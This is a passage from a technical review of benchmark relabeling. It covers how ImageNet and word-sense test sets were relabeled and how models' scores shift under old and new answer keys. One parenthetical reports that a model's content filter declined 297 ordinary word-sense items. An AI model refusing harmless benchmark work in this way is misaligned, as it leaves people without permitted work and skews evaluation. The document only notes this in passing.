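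Beyer and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that much recent progress came from exploiting biases in the labeling procedure, because models could be using an ordinary clue to the old labels. If a search for "desktop computer" mostly returns pictures with a large computer in the middle, a model that names the most prominent object will beat the oracle without learning anything odd about ImageNet.

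Tsipras and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. On 650 photographs, most of their annotators chose a main object other than the one the old label names, so a model that relied on prominence should tend to avoid that label. Models still predicted it far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

Their example is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the Prussian army. A photograph in this class usually shows a soldier, often in uniform, and people say the main object is the "military uniform", which is also an ImageNet class. But photographs labeled "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet, so a spike in the picture is a strong clue that the recorded label is "pickelhaube". A model that follows this clue will score well on ImageNet.

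Models can learn a labeling habit only if it corresponds to visible differences between the photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found some pairs of similar classes that none of their models could tell apart much better than chance. They suspect that the image search had mixed up the pictures of the two classes, in which case the models had no difference to learn.

Both experiments concern photographs for which the old label is still one valid answer, so they explain a flatter line better than a reversal. Beyer and colleagues also trained the same networks for different lengths of time, and here new accuracy sometimes fell as old accuracy rose. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the table shows changes from a standard run of 90 epochs:

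| Network | 270 epochs, old labels | 270 epochs, ReaL | 900 epochs, old labels | 900 epochs, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| ResNet-101 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| ResNet-152 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

With 270 epochs, ResNet-152 rose from 78.0% to 78.3% on the old labels and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% on ReaL. These are medians of three runs, and 0.3 points is about 150 photographs. If the shorter and longer runs differed on 10% of the photographs, the 95% margin of error would be about 140 photographs, before allowing for variation between runs, so the ResNet-152 reversal is weak evidence by itself. The pattern across the table is more convincing, since the change in ReaL accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than the change in old-label accuracy in all six comparisons. The reversal also disappeared when the team removed photographs with doubtful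 labels before training.

Kisel and colleagues were studying prompts, but they in effect ran a more direct test. They sent photographs to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL in batches of ten, which were either a random mix or all had the same old label. When all ten had the same old label, the models often gave the whole batch one answer.

| Model | Batches | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mixed | 75.8% | 80.8% |
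| GPT-4o | same old label | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | mixed | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | same old label | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Both conditions used the same models and the same 6,250 photographs. Grouping gave the models some information about the old labels, and that alone turned GPT-4o's five-point gain from relabeling into a loss of 1.4 points. Its accuracy on the new labels still rose with grouping, because most old labels are also valid new ones. Trained classifiers learn about the old labels in another way, but the effect on the two scores should be similar.

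### Other explanations for the gains

The new labels may be wrong. When the annotators working with Kisel and colleagues reconsidered photographs they had labeled differently from GPT-4o, they decided that their own correction was completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. These errors made up about a quarter of all their single-label corrections. In a test with just 36 such photographs, GPT-4o had to choose among the old label, the new label and two random classes, and it picked the new label only about half the time.

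So some of the rejected labels that EVA-02 repeats are probably correct, and its m of 61% overstates how much of the old rule's error it has learned. A more accurate classifier would also repeat correct old labels more often, which could produce part of the trend from InternVL3.5 to EVA-02. This is a weaker explanation for the difference between SigLIP2-g and DINOv3, because they have the same accuracy on the old labels.

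Another possibility is that relabeling mostly helps models that had trouble with ImageNet's class names. EVA-02 learned the class "tiger cat" from the training photographs with that label. GPT-5.4 has only the class name, so it may call a tiger from that class a "tiger", which a careful new annotator would accept but which is wrong under the old labels. This is hard to separate from the main explanation, because learning the old rule includes learning what ImageNet's makers put under "tiger cat".

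The prompt also affects the scores, but it mostly changes their level rather than the gain from relabeling. GPT-4o matched 70.9% of the old labels when Kisel and colleagues let it answer freely and mapped each answer to the nearest class name. It matched 76.4% when they gave it all 1,000 names and mapped only the answers that weren't on the list. Relabeling raised these scores by 6.7 and 6.0 points, and accuracy on disputed photographs with one valid class was 38% with both prompts. Volkov and colleagues used the free-answer prompt for GPT-5.4, so its score of 72.5% on the old labels may be too low, but a different prompt would probably not remove the gain.

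Suggestions from models are a more serious concern. GPT-4o's accuracy on disputed photographs with one valid class rose from 34% to 55% after annotators saw its answers. However, the values of m and n above come from labels the annotators chose before they saw those answers, when GPT-4o already led EVA-02 by 11 points on the same photographs. Earlier suggestions could still have favored the SigLIP models, as they could on ReImageNet.

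An expert's labels for the weasel family provide a check. Kisel and colleagues scored models on 159 photographs that the expert could identify, and the expert had rejected the old label for 47 of them.

| Model | Old labels | Expert's labels | Repeats the rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 73.6% | 80.5% | 16 of 47 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% | 3 of 47 |
| SigLIP2-g | 67.9% | 91.8% | 4 of 47 |

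Both GPT-4o and SigLIP2-g overtake EVA-02. GPT-4o leads by only six photographs, which is too few to rule out chance, and much of that lead comes from calling nearly everything ferret-like a ferret. It recognized all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats, while EVA-02 recognized 39 ferrets and 23 polecats. This helps GPT-4o's score because the expert moved many photographs into the ferret class. SigLIP2-g's lead is more convincing because it recognized 59 ferrets and 22 polecats, and its 18-photograph margin over EVA-02 is statistically significant.

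A change in how common each answer is can reorder models even if none of them learned the old rule. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Two versions of InternVL2.5 had some of the best F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) on the old labels but fell to the bottom on the corrected ones. The rankings for precision and recall followed how often each model says "yes", and the corrected set no longer had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Before attributing a reversal to the old rule, it is worth checking whether the models that gained simply favor answers that became more common.

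### Random errors in the training labels

Old and new accuracy can also move in opposite directions when the labeling rule stays the same. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on randomly wrong labels and tested on shifted data.

Their theory concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. A few signal features determine the true label, and many nuisance features are unrelated to it. If some training labels are flipped at random, the signal features contradict those labels, so a classifier that fits every training label exactly has to use the nuisance features to memorize the flipped ones. This does little harm on more data of the same kind, but a lot if the nuisance features in the test data shift in an unfavorable direction.

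The theorem has three conditions. The weights on the k nuisance features that the classifier uses must have sizes between τ and M. The average shift must push against those weights, with a strength of at least γ. And the classifier's highest positive score, C, must be no more than τγk, so that the shift can overturn it. Then the shift flips the classifier's answer on any example with a positive score with a probability of at least

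1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²),

and σ limits how much the shift varies around its average.

With the made-up values τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.25 and C = 1, a classifier that uses 50 nuisance features has an answer flipped at least 22% of the time, and one that uses 100 has an answer flipped at least 99% of the time. In simulations with 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets gave the classifier more errors to memorize, and it used more nuisance features. Its accuracy rose on the original kind of data and fell on the shifted kind.

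In these simulations, Sanyal and colleagues pushed each nuisance feature against the sign of the trained classifier's weight on it, a case that the toy proof by Miller and colleagues rules out. As they turned the shift toward a direction unrelated to the weights, the usual positive relationship returned.

They also found the effect in images, where the shift did not depend on the trained model. In Colored MNIST, a network decides whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the digit's color is a misleading clue, less closely tied to the label in the test set than in training. The team trained networks of different widths until they fitted every training label. Accuracy on the two distributions rose together when few labels were flipped, but one fell as the other rose when many were.

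The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. The region of the world predicted the label for 90% of the training images, and the test images came from a later period. The team trained about 400 models. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and the models fitted the corrupted labels exactly, the relationship was negative. It was positive with clean labels, and more weakly positive when the models did not fully fit the corrupted labels. When region was not linked to the label, corrupted labels left almost no relationship. The relationship was therefore negative only when the labels were corrupted, the models fitted them exactly, and region was a misleading clue.

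Relabeling ImageNet differs in two ways. First, the photographs do not change, so the features do not shift and the theorem does not apply. Second, a model can memorize random errors in the training set, but this does not help it predict which test labels are wrong or which wrong classes were assigned. If the rejected labels were all random errors, m would be close to zero with 1,000 classes. EVA-02's 61% is possible only because many of the rejected labels follow a pattern or are correct.

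Some of ImageNet's wrong labels may still be close to random. Guo found 1,892 validation photographs for which none of the 66 supervised classifiers in one comparison predicted the old label. ReImageNet rejects the old label for 61% of those with a firm annotation, or about 1,100 photographs. These account for a fifth of all the labels it rejects. At least one of the 66 classifiers predicted each of the other rejected labels.

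The two effects can also occur together. In the 900-epoch runs by Beyer and colleagues, accuracy fell on both sets of labels, as expected if the networks had begun to memorize individual errors. It fell further on ReaL, which suggests that the networks were also following the old labeling rule.

A model can improve on the original data and get worse on the new data even when no labels are wrong. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations between the two accuracies. They attribute these to features that help on the original data but mislead on the shifted data. They used Camelyon17, the tumor slides from different hospitals, and retrained only the last layer of ten existing networks for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the original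 data and lowered it on the new hospital's slides. When they plotted only the ten-epoch versions of all ten networks, the points formed a vertical line and the negative pattern disappeared, because the networks differed so much from one another.

A plot of finished models from many laboratories could hide the effect of changed labels in the same way. Scoring one model on both sets of labels at many points during training would show whether its accuracy on the new labels peaks before its accuracy on the old ones.

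## One set of predictions scored against three answer keys: word senses

A text benchmark for word sense disambiguation has also had three successive sets of labels. The task is to choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "crane" means the machine or the bird. Systems usually choose from the senses listed for the word in WordNet, the database behind ImageNet's classes.

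Many English word-sense systems train on SemCor, a 1993 corpus with about 226,000 sense labels. Raganato and colleagues assembled the standard test set in 2017 from five public competitions held between 2001 and 2015. It has 7,253 items, each a word in a sentence. The training and test labels use the same dictionary but come from different projects, so the old test labels probably follow the training data's labeling rules less closely than ImageNet's old test labels do.

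Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, produced the second answer key. They asked a linguist with long experience of WordNet to revise the labels. The linguist could keep a label, add other acceptable senses, or mark the label as wrong. For example, the old key labeled "ties" with the Iraqi oil ministry as contests that end in a draw. The revised key has 4,917 items and leaves out items from the 2007 competition, which researchers usually use for tuning, and words with only one sense.

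Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) present the third key, lexEN, in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They corrected the Maru key further, then scored the same saved predictions against all three keys.

### How lexEN chose and corrected its items

Having three professional lexicographers review all 4,917 items would have cost too much, so Philippov and colleagues used models to find the suspicious ones. Eight variants of GPT-5.5, a large language model from OpenAI, answered every item, and an item went to review if at least six of them disagreed with its Maru label. Two other panel members, SANDWiCH and an ensemble of mostly older systems, helped grade how strongly the models agreed on an alternative but could not flag items. This flagged 363 items, and lowering the threshold to five would have added 59.

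The lexicographers worked independently. They saw each word in context with all its WordNet senses, and either chose the best one or said they could not answer. They did not know the Maru label or which models' answers differed from it, but the software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had marked as plausible. The instructions warned that the highlighted senses were not hints, but nobody measured whether the highlighting influenced the choices. One of the three lexicographers is also an author of the paper.

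If two of the three chose the same sense, it became the label. Otherwise the item was dropped.

| Outcome of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| New label | 211 |
| Maru label kept | 96 |
| Dropped because at least two lexicographers could not answer | 27 |
| Dropped because all three disagreed | 29 |
| All reviewed items | 363 |

In one corrected item, a journalist describes the rhetoric that had dominated some talks for the past week. The Maru label for "week" was the sense meaning seven days starting on a Sunday. All three lexicographers chose the sense meaning any seven consecutive days.

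LexEN has 4,861 items, of which 4,554 keep their Maru label without review.

### The three scores

The table gives each system's accuracy on those 4,861 items under each key. The first six systems are large language models. The next four are supervised systems, which learned from labeled examples of word senses, and the last picks each word's most frequent sense.

| System | Raganato | Maru | lexEN | Total change |
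|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% | +8.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% | +7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | +6.5 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
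| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | +2.7 |

SANDWiCH is first of the eleven under the Raganato key and sixth under the other two.

Because the predictions and sentences are fixed, every change within a row comes from the labels. It cannot come from harder or easier text, a different prompt, random variation between runs or a change in which items are scored. The comparison does not show that the new labels are better, or why some systems gain more than others.

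Using the same items in all three columns affects the level of the scores. On each of the 56 dropped items, most GPT-5.5 variants rejected the Maru label, so GPT-5.5 would presumably get nearly all of them wrong under the Maru key. Including them would lower its score on that key from 91.8% to about 91%.

Differences in starting accuracy do not explain the pattern. Gemma 4 26B and ConSeC both score 81.8% under the Raganato key, yet Gemma gains 7.6 points and ConSeC gains 3.1. GPT-4o mini starts slightly below BEM and gains twice as much.

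A bias learned from SemCor could be responsible. Maru and colleagues found that BEM and ESCHER overuse the sense that WordNet lists first, normally the most common one. They chose it for 72.6% and 71.2% of the items in the full Raganato set, but it was correct for only 65.2%. However, always picking the most frequent sense scores 2.7 points higher with the new keys than before, so they do not penalize common senses overall. The supervised systems' mistakes seem to be mostly on items that the new keys did not correct. Errors in SemCor probably contribute, because ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM all improved when Philippov and colleagues retrained them on a relabeled version.

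### Why did SANDWiCH fall?

SANDWiCH's fall looks like the reversal in the previous section, where a model that has learned the old rule well loses when the rule changes. But there are other explanations, and some involve how SANDWiCH was trained.

Guzman-Olivares, Quijano-Sanchez and Liberatore (2025), in *SANDWiCH*, describe a system that first shortlists up to 30 senses for a word. It then scores each sense together with its neighbors in BabelNet, a network of related meanings, and picks the best group. They report training on SemCor and tuning on data from the 2007 competition, but they also write that they trained the first step on SemCor "combined with datasets from" the Raganato collection. This could mean the collection's training data or its test sets.

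If it means the test sets, SANDWiCH had been exposed to some of the old answers, including wrong ones. It would then score well under the Raganato key and lose points wherever a later key corrected an answer it had memorized. That would be a leak of test labels rather than a learned general labeling habit. The effect might be limited, because the first step only makes the shortlist.

Another possible cause is that SANDWiCH is built on BabelNet, which distinguishes fewer senses than WordNet. Guzman-Olivares and colleagues reported 89.0% on the full Raganato set, counting an answer as correct if its BabelNet meanings overlapped with those of the right answer. Philippov and colleagues required the exact WordNet sense, which is harder for a system built on broader meanings. But this cannot fully explain the drop, because SANDWiCH's score also falls from key to key when similar senses count as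 the same.

Training on SemCor is not enough to cause a fall either. ESCHER, BEM and ConSeC were all trained on it, ConSeC along with WordNet's own labeled examples, and all three gained.

SANDWiCH loses 0.9 points, or about 44 items, when scored against lexEN instead of the Maru key. Only 211 labels changed, so at most 211 of its answers could switch between right and wrong, and the 95% margin is at most about 28 items. The loss is therefore larger than chance would explain. The earlier loss of 0.5 points, or about 24 items, would be within its 95% margin if more than about 150 answers switched between right and wrong.

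The results show that SANDWiCH's lead depended on the Raganato key. It would take a version retrained on documented data to tell whether the model had learned an old labeling rule, been trained on some test answers or lost accuracy in the conversion to WordNet.

### GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels could change

GPT-5.5 gains the most from lexEN, and GPT-5.5 also decided which items the lexicographers reviewed. Philippov and colleagues counted how many answers changed status between the Maru key and lexEN:

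| System | Right only under Maru | Right only under lexEN | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 190 | 185 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 177 | 160 |
| ConSeC | 79 | 113 | 34 |
| BEM | 79 | 95 | 16 |

GPT-5.5 has just 5 losses because the lexicographers reviewed an item only if most GPT-5.5 variants had already disagreed with its label. A correction could therefore rarely turn a right GPT-5.5 answer into a wrong one. If GPT-5.5 agreed with a wrong Maru label and ConSeC had the right answer, nobody reviewed the item, and ConSeC's answer still counts as wrong.

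Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this advantage for language models and tested whether it was specific to GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, had no part in the selection and still gained 2.8 points from the last correction. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, gained 3.3. Its case is stronger because Anthropic released it after the selection was finished. (Its content filter declined 297 items, which another Claude model answered instead, but leaving those out barely changes the result.)

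These gains are good evidence that the lexicographers did not simply adopt GPT-5.5's quirks. They are weaker evidence against a bias toward language models in general, because such models tend to give the same answers. Cohen's κ measures this agreement. It is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. On the 307 reviewed items that lexEN kept, κ averages 0.79 across pairs of the three leading models but 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer, so Claude would probably have flagged many of the same items as GPT-5.5.

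The team also looked at the 56 corrections where neither SANDWiCH nor the ensemble had disagreed with the old label. On these, the corrections raised the scores of Gemini and Claude and lowered those of the supervised systems. Any system that gave the old label necessarily lost points when the label changed, so the supervised systems' losses are not very informative.

Philippov and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.5 does not lead on the 307 reviewed items. It scores 66.1% and Claude 68.1%, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Because of how the items were selected, though, GPT-5.5's total is weak evidence about whether the corrections favor it. Of its 203 correct answers, at least 190 are on the 211 corrected items, which leaves at most 13 on the 96 items where the lexicographers kept the Maru label. Claude has at least 177 correct answers on the corrected items and at most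 32 on the others. Reviewing only the labels that GPT-5.5 disputes would produce this pattern, with GPT-5.5 ahead where the lexicographers agreed with it and behind where they did not.

The 4,554 unreviewed items are a bigger gap. GPT-5.5 scores about 97.6% on them, but they went unreviewed because most of its variants did not dispute the label. Philippov and colleagues checked them with five model families from outside the panel. All five disputed the label on 16 items, and at least four did on 51 (1.1%). This suggests that few errors that models can spot remain. The check cannot reveal errors that models share with the label, as happened with the reviewed phrase "negotiation text". The Maru label for "negotiation" was the discussion sense, which all three leading models also chose, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

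Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items the same way would show how common such errors are. Philippov and colleagues have not done this but say they intend to.

SANDWiCH is already sixth under the Maru key, which predates GPT-5.5, so the change at the top of the ranking does not depend on GPT-5.5's selection. GPT-5.5 gains 6.4 points from Raganato to Maru, and ConSeC gains 2.4. That 4.0-point difference is more than half of the 7.1-point difference over both steps.

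The first step has a different weakness: newer language models may have been trained on the Maru key's answers, which have been public since 2022. Philippov and colleagues argue against memorization because GPT-5.5 moved toward the corrected labels on the 211 changed items. But GPT-5.5 had rejected the published labels on those items, so they provide little evidence about whether it memorized the labels it accepted. The lexEN labels did not exist when the models were trained, so memorized answers cannot explain the gains from the second step.

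### Fine and broad senses

The list of senses is also part of the label rule. WordNet often separates meanings that a reader would not, and the lexicographers frequently disagreed about which one applied. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Fleiss' κ, which extends the idea of Cohen's κ to three or more raters, was 0.537. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

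where P is the share of pairs of raters who agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Here two lexicographers agreed 54.4% of the time on average, and chance agreement was about 1.5%, so κ = (0.544 − 0.015) / 0.985 = 0.537. This figure describes disputed items and would presumably be higher for a random sample.

Philippov and colleagues then merged similar senses and scored the same choices again. They used a map made for the language-learning product of Glite, the company where most of them work, which groups 10,412 WordNet senses into 6,505 broader concepts. For example, the map treats as one concept three senses of "says" that had divided the lexicographers on a news report: expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring an opinion. After merging, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the items and κ rose to 0.740.

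Merging also raises every system's accuracy:

| System | Raganato, merged | Maru, merged | lexEN, merged | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 97.4% | 98.7% | +4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.8% | 97.6% | 98.7% | +3.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.6% | +3.1 |
| SANDWiCH | 94.9% | 93.9% | 93.4% | −1.5 |
| ConSeC | 93.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% | +0.6 |
| ESCHER | 90.6% | 91.2% | 91.1% | +0.5 |
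| BEM | 90.5% | 91.4% | 91.0% | +0.5 |

The gains from relabeling are much smaller here, so most of the corrections must have replaced one sense with another that the map treats as equivalent. SANDWiCH still drops from first place, and under lexEN it is now behind ConSeC as well.

Merging senses shrinks GPT-5.5's lead over ConSeC under lexEN from 10.7 points to 4.8. This does not mean that the lead came mostly from fine distinctions between senses, because merging cuts GPT-5.5's errors by a larger proportion than ConSeC's. ConSeC makes 3.4 times as many errors as GPT-5.5 with fine senses (15.1% against 4.4%) and 4.7 times as many with merged senses (6.1% against 1.3%).

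Some of the improvement is automatic because merging, like lenient scoring, can only turn wrong answers into right ones. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues made 1,000 random maps with the same group sizes as the real one. On the 307 reviewed items, random merging raised the leading models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, and the real map raised it by 19 to 22. So about half the gain comes from having fewer choices, and the rest from merging the senses that people and models confuse.

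The team repeated the analysis with three public sense maps made by others. Accuracy and agreement rose with all four maps, but most with Glite's own. The three leading models averaged 66.3% on the reviewed items with fine senses, between 78.3% and 81.2% with the public maps, and 87.0% with Glite's. The lexicographers' κ was between 0.575 and 0.683 with the public maps and 0.740 with Glite's.

Merging fine senses under lexEN raises ConSeC's accuracy by 9.0 points, more than the 3.1 points it gains from the two label corrections together. GPT-5.5 gains more from the corrections (10.2 points) than from merging (3.1 points).

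## Separating changed labels from changed images

In the word-sense comparison, every change in a score came from the labels, because the sentences and the systems' answers stayed the same. A newly collected test set gives no such assurance. It has new photographs and often new annotators, so a model may score lower because the pictures are harder, because people now accept different answers, or both. Separating the causes takes four accuracies for the same model:

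| | Old label rule | New label rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old images** | A | B |
| **New images** | C | D |

Someone who compares a model's usual score with its score on a new, newly labeled test set knows only A and D. The drop between them has three parts:

A − D = (A − C) + (A − B) + (B + C − A − D).

The image part, A − C, is the drop that the new photographs cause under the old rule. The label part, A − B, is the drop that the new labels cause on the old photographs, and it is negative if relabeling raises accuracy. The rest of the drop is the interaction, (B − D) − (A − C), which is the drop between the two sets of photographs under the new rule minus the same drop under the old rule. The interaction is zero if relabeling raises accuracy by the same amount on both sets.

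In a constructed example, the old labeling rule accepts only the one recorded label, while the new rule accepts a label for any object in the photograph. The new test set has harder photographs than the old one, and twice as many photographs with several objects.

| Photographs | Share of their set | Accuracy, old rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, one object | 80% | 85% | 85% |
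| Old, several objects | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| New, one object | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| New, several objects | 40% | 55% | 85% |

This gives A = 80%, B = 86%, C = 67% and D = 79%. The image part of the drop from A to D is 13 points, but a label part of −6 and an interaction of −6 offset most of it. The total drop is therefore only 1 point, which makes the new images look about as easy as the old ones. The interaction arises because relabeling adds 30 points on images with several objects, and the new set has twice as many such images.

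When researchers say that labels "explain" part of a drop on new photographs, they usually mean the interaction. In the example, the drop between the two sets is 13 points under the old rule and 7 under the new one, so the old rule accounted for 6 of the 13 points.

The calculation works only if B and D use labels made under the same new rule. Suppose the people who relabel the new photographs also accept barely visible objects, and this adds 4 points to D. The drop under the new rule then shrinks from 7 points to 3, though the photographs are no easier.

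### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) set out to measure C. They wanted new photographs labeled under the old rule, so they repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period and showed grids of 48 candidates to workers on Mechanical Turk, with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers saw each grid. A photograph's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who marked it as showing the class.

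Each grid also included some of the old validation photographs, so the team could measure how often workers selected them. For each class, the team then drew ten new photographs with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs.

Accuracy on it was 11 to 14 points lower for most models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. In plain percentages, the fitted line was

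new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Chance in which 10,000 photographs are drawn can shift accuracy by about 1 point either way. Later models gained slightly more on the new set than on the old one, with a slope of 1.11, whereas overfitting should have made them gain less. Recht and colleagues had suspected overfitting because researchers had tuned models on the same validation photographs for almost a decade. The team could not rule out that this tuning had added about the same amount to every model's drop in accuracy.

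They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder, and tested this by drawing two more sets from the same Flickr candidates:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

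The labels in all three sets had been reviewed, yet the average accuracies span 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

In the two-by-two comparison, part of a change in annotators can appear as a change in images. ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject a proposed label, and a photograph left the dataset if too many of them rejected it. A stricter crowd would therefore keep a different set of photographs, without changing the labels of those that remain.

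Recht and colleagues also suggested how harder photographs could produce an accuracy line. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each model has a skill s. If a model is right with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole set has the probit

(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

The probits for any two test sets then lie on a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1). Harder photographs move the line down, and the ranking of models stays the same. A revised label rule violates the assumption that a photograph has one difficulty for all models. The school bus with the old label "passenger car" is easy under the old rule for a model that has learned ImageNet's labeling patterns, but those same patterns make it hard under the new rule.

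### Why the matching failed

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new photographs were less recognizable than the matching implied. Their explanation starts from the fact that ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph.

They compare it to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in one pile always lands heads, and the coins in the other are fair. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, the kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones. But if the kept coins are flipped again, they will land heads about half the time.

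Flickr's search results include many pictures that fit the class badly, whereas the old validation photographs had already passed one round of checking. So if eight of ten workers select a photograph, that count is probably a little too high for a Flickr photograph and a little too low for an old one. Pairing photographs with the same count therefore tends to put a less recognizable picture in the new set.

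In a simplified model of this, true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the old set. If n workers judge each photograph, the matched set is a mixture of the two:

n / (n + α + β) × old set + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × unfiltered Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture is unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers it would be 9%.

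Engstrom and colleagues then remeasured selection frequencies with 40 workers per photograph. The old photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the original measurements the new ones were 2 points higher. Data from the original experiment are consistent with this result. When the team repeated the matching with five workers' votes instead of ten, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

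To estimate C for equally recognizable photographs, they reweighted the photographs in ImageNet-V2 to match the old set's selection frequencies. With the new measurements, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 workers leave some noise, so they tried two corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. The slope of the accuracy line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, so better models no longer had a clear extra advantage on the new photographs.

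These estimates divide the image part further, into about 8 points for less recognizable pictures and about 4 for everything else, but they don't show what made the pictures less recognizable. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that workers' criteria may have changed between the two experiments. Both the original and later workers had accepted the old photographs, but only the later workers had accepted the new ones. If so, some of the apparent image effect would come from a changed labeling rule, which the team had no way to correct for.

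### Do photographs with several objects explain the drop?

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 comes largely from scoring against a single label. The 315 models they tested lost 6 to 14 points when only one label per photograph was accepted, but 0 to 11 points when all valid labels were accepted. Under the second scoring, 78 of the models lost less than 1 point.

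Tsipras and colleagues found that, on the old photographs, models do much worse on pictures with several objects than on pictures with one if only the recorded label counts as correct, but about equally well on both if any object in the picture counts. A new set with more multi-object pictures would therefore lower single-label accuracy even if models recognized its objects just as well. This explanation of the drop is plausible, but Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, already describe it as confirmed.

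That is too strong, because B and D came from different labeling rules. The 2024 study used ReaL for the old photographs, with 1.23 labels per photograph, and the relabeling by Anzaku and colleagues for ImageNet-V2, with about 1.9. The ImageNet-V2 annotators had 20 suggested labels for every photograph, while ReaL's raters never saw half of the old photographs. A rule that accepts more labels on the new set would narrow the gap even if both sets had equally many objects per photograph.

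How much the extra multi-label photographs can explain depends on how many there are. If only their share differs between the two sets, the drop that they cause is

(share in new set − share in old set) × (accuracy on single-label photographs − accuracy on multi-label ones).

In the labels that the 2024 study used, the shares of multi-label photographs are about 16% and 48%. If models score 25 points lower on these photographs than on single-label ones (an invented figure), the difference in shares explains about 8 points of the drop. In the samples that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, the shares were only 30.0% and 34.4%, so the same 25-point gap would explain only about 1 point. Even a model that got every single-label photograph right and every multi-label one wrong would lose only 4.4 points.

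The expert figures are uncertain too. The 4.4-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points with samples of 1,000, and Anzaku and colleagues note that it is unclear which version of ImageNet-V2 the sample came from. Still, one team judged both sets, so comparing their shares is more trustworthy than comparing shares from ReaL and a different project.

The 2024 study also contains evidence that the changed images still have an effect. Its strictest measure scores a model's whole set of predicted labels, groups photographs by how many labels they have, and gives each group equal weight. The number of multi-label photographs therefore cannot affect the result, but models still lost up to 6 points on ImageNet-V2.

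The studies fill these cells:

| Study | A: old images, old rule | B: old images, new rule | C: new images, old rule | D: new images, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | yes | | yes | |
| Engstrom and colleagues | yes | | yes, reweighted | |
| Tsipras and colleagues | yes | yes | | |
| Anzaku and colleagues | yes | ReaL | yes | a different new rule |

The 8 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency cannot be added to a multi-label effect, because the same photograph can contribute to both. If workers overlook a mouse on a crowded desk, for example, the photograph has both a low selection frequency and several valid labels. Comparing accuracy on photographs with the same selection frequency but different numbers of labels would show how much the two effects overlap.

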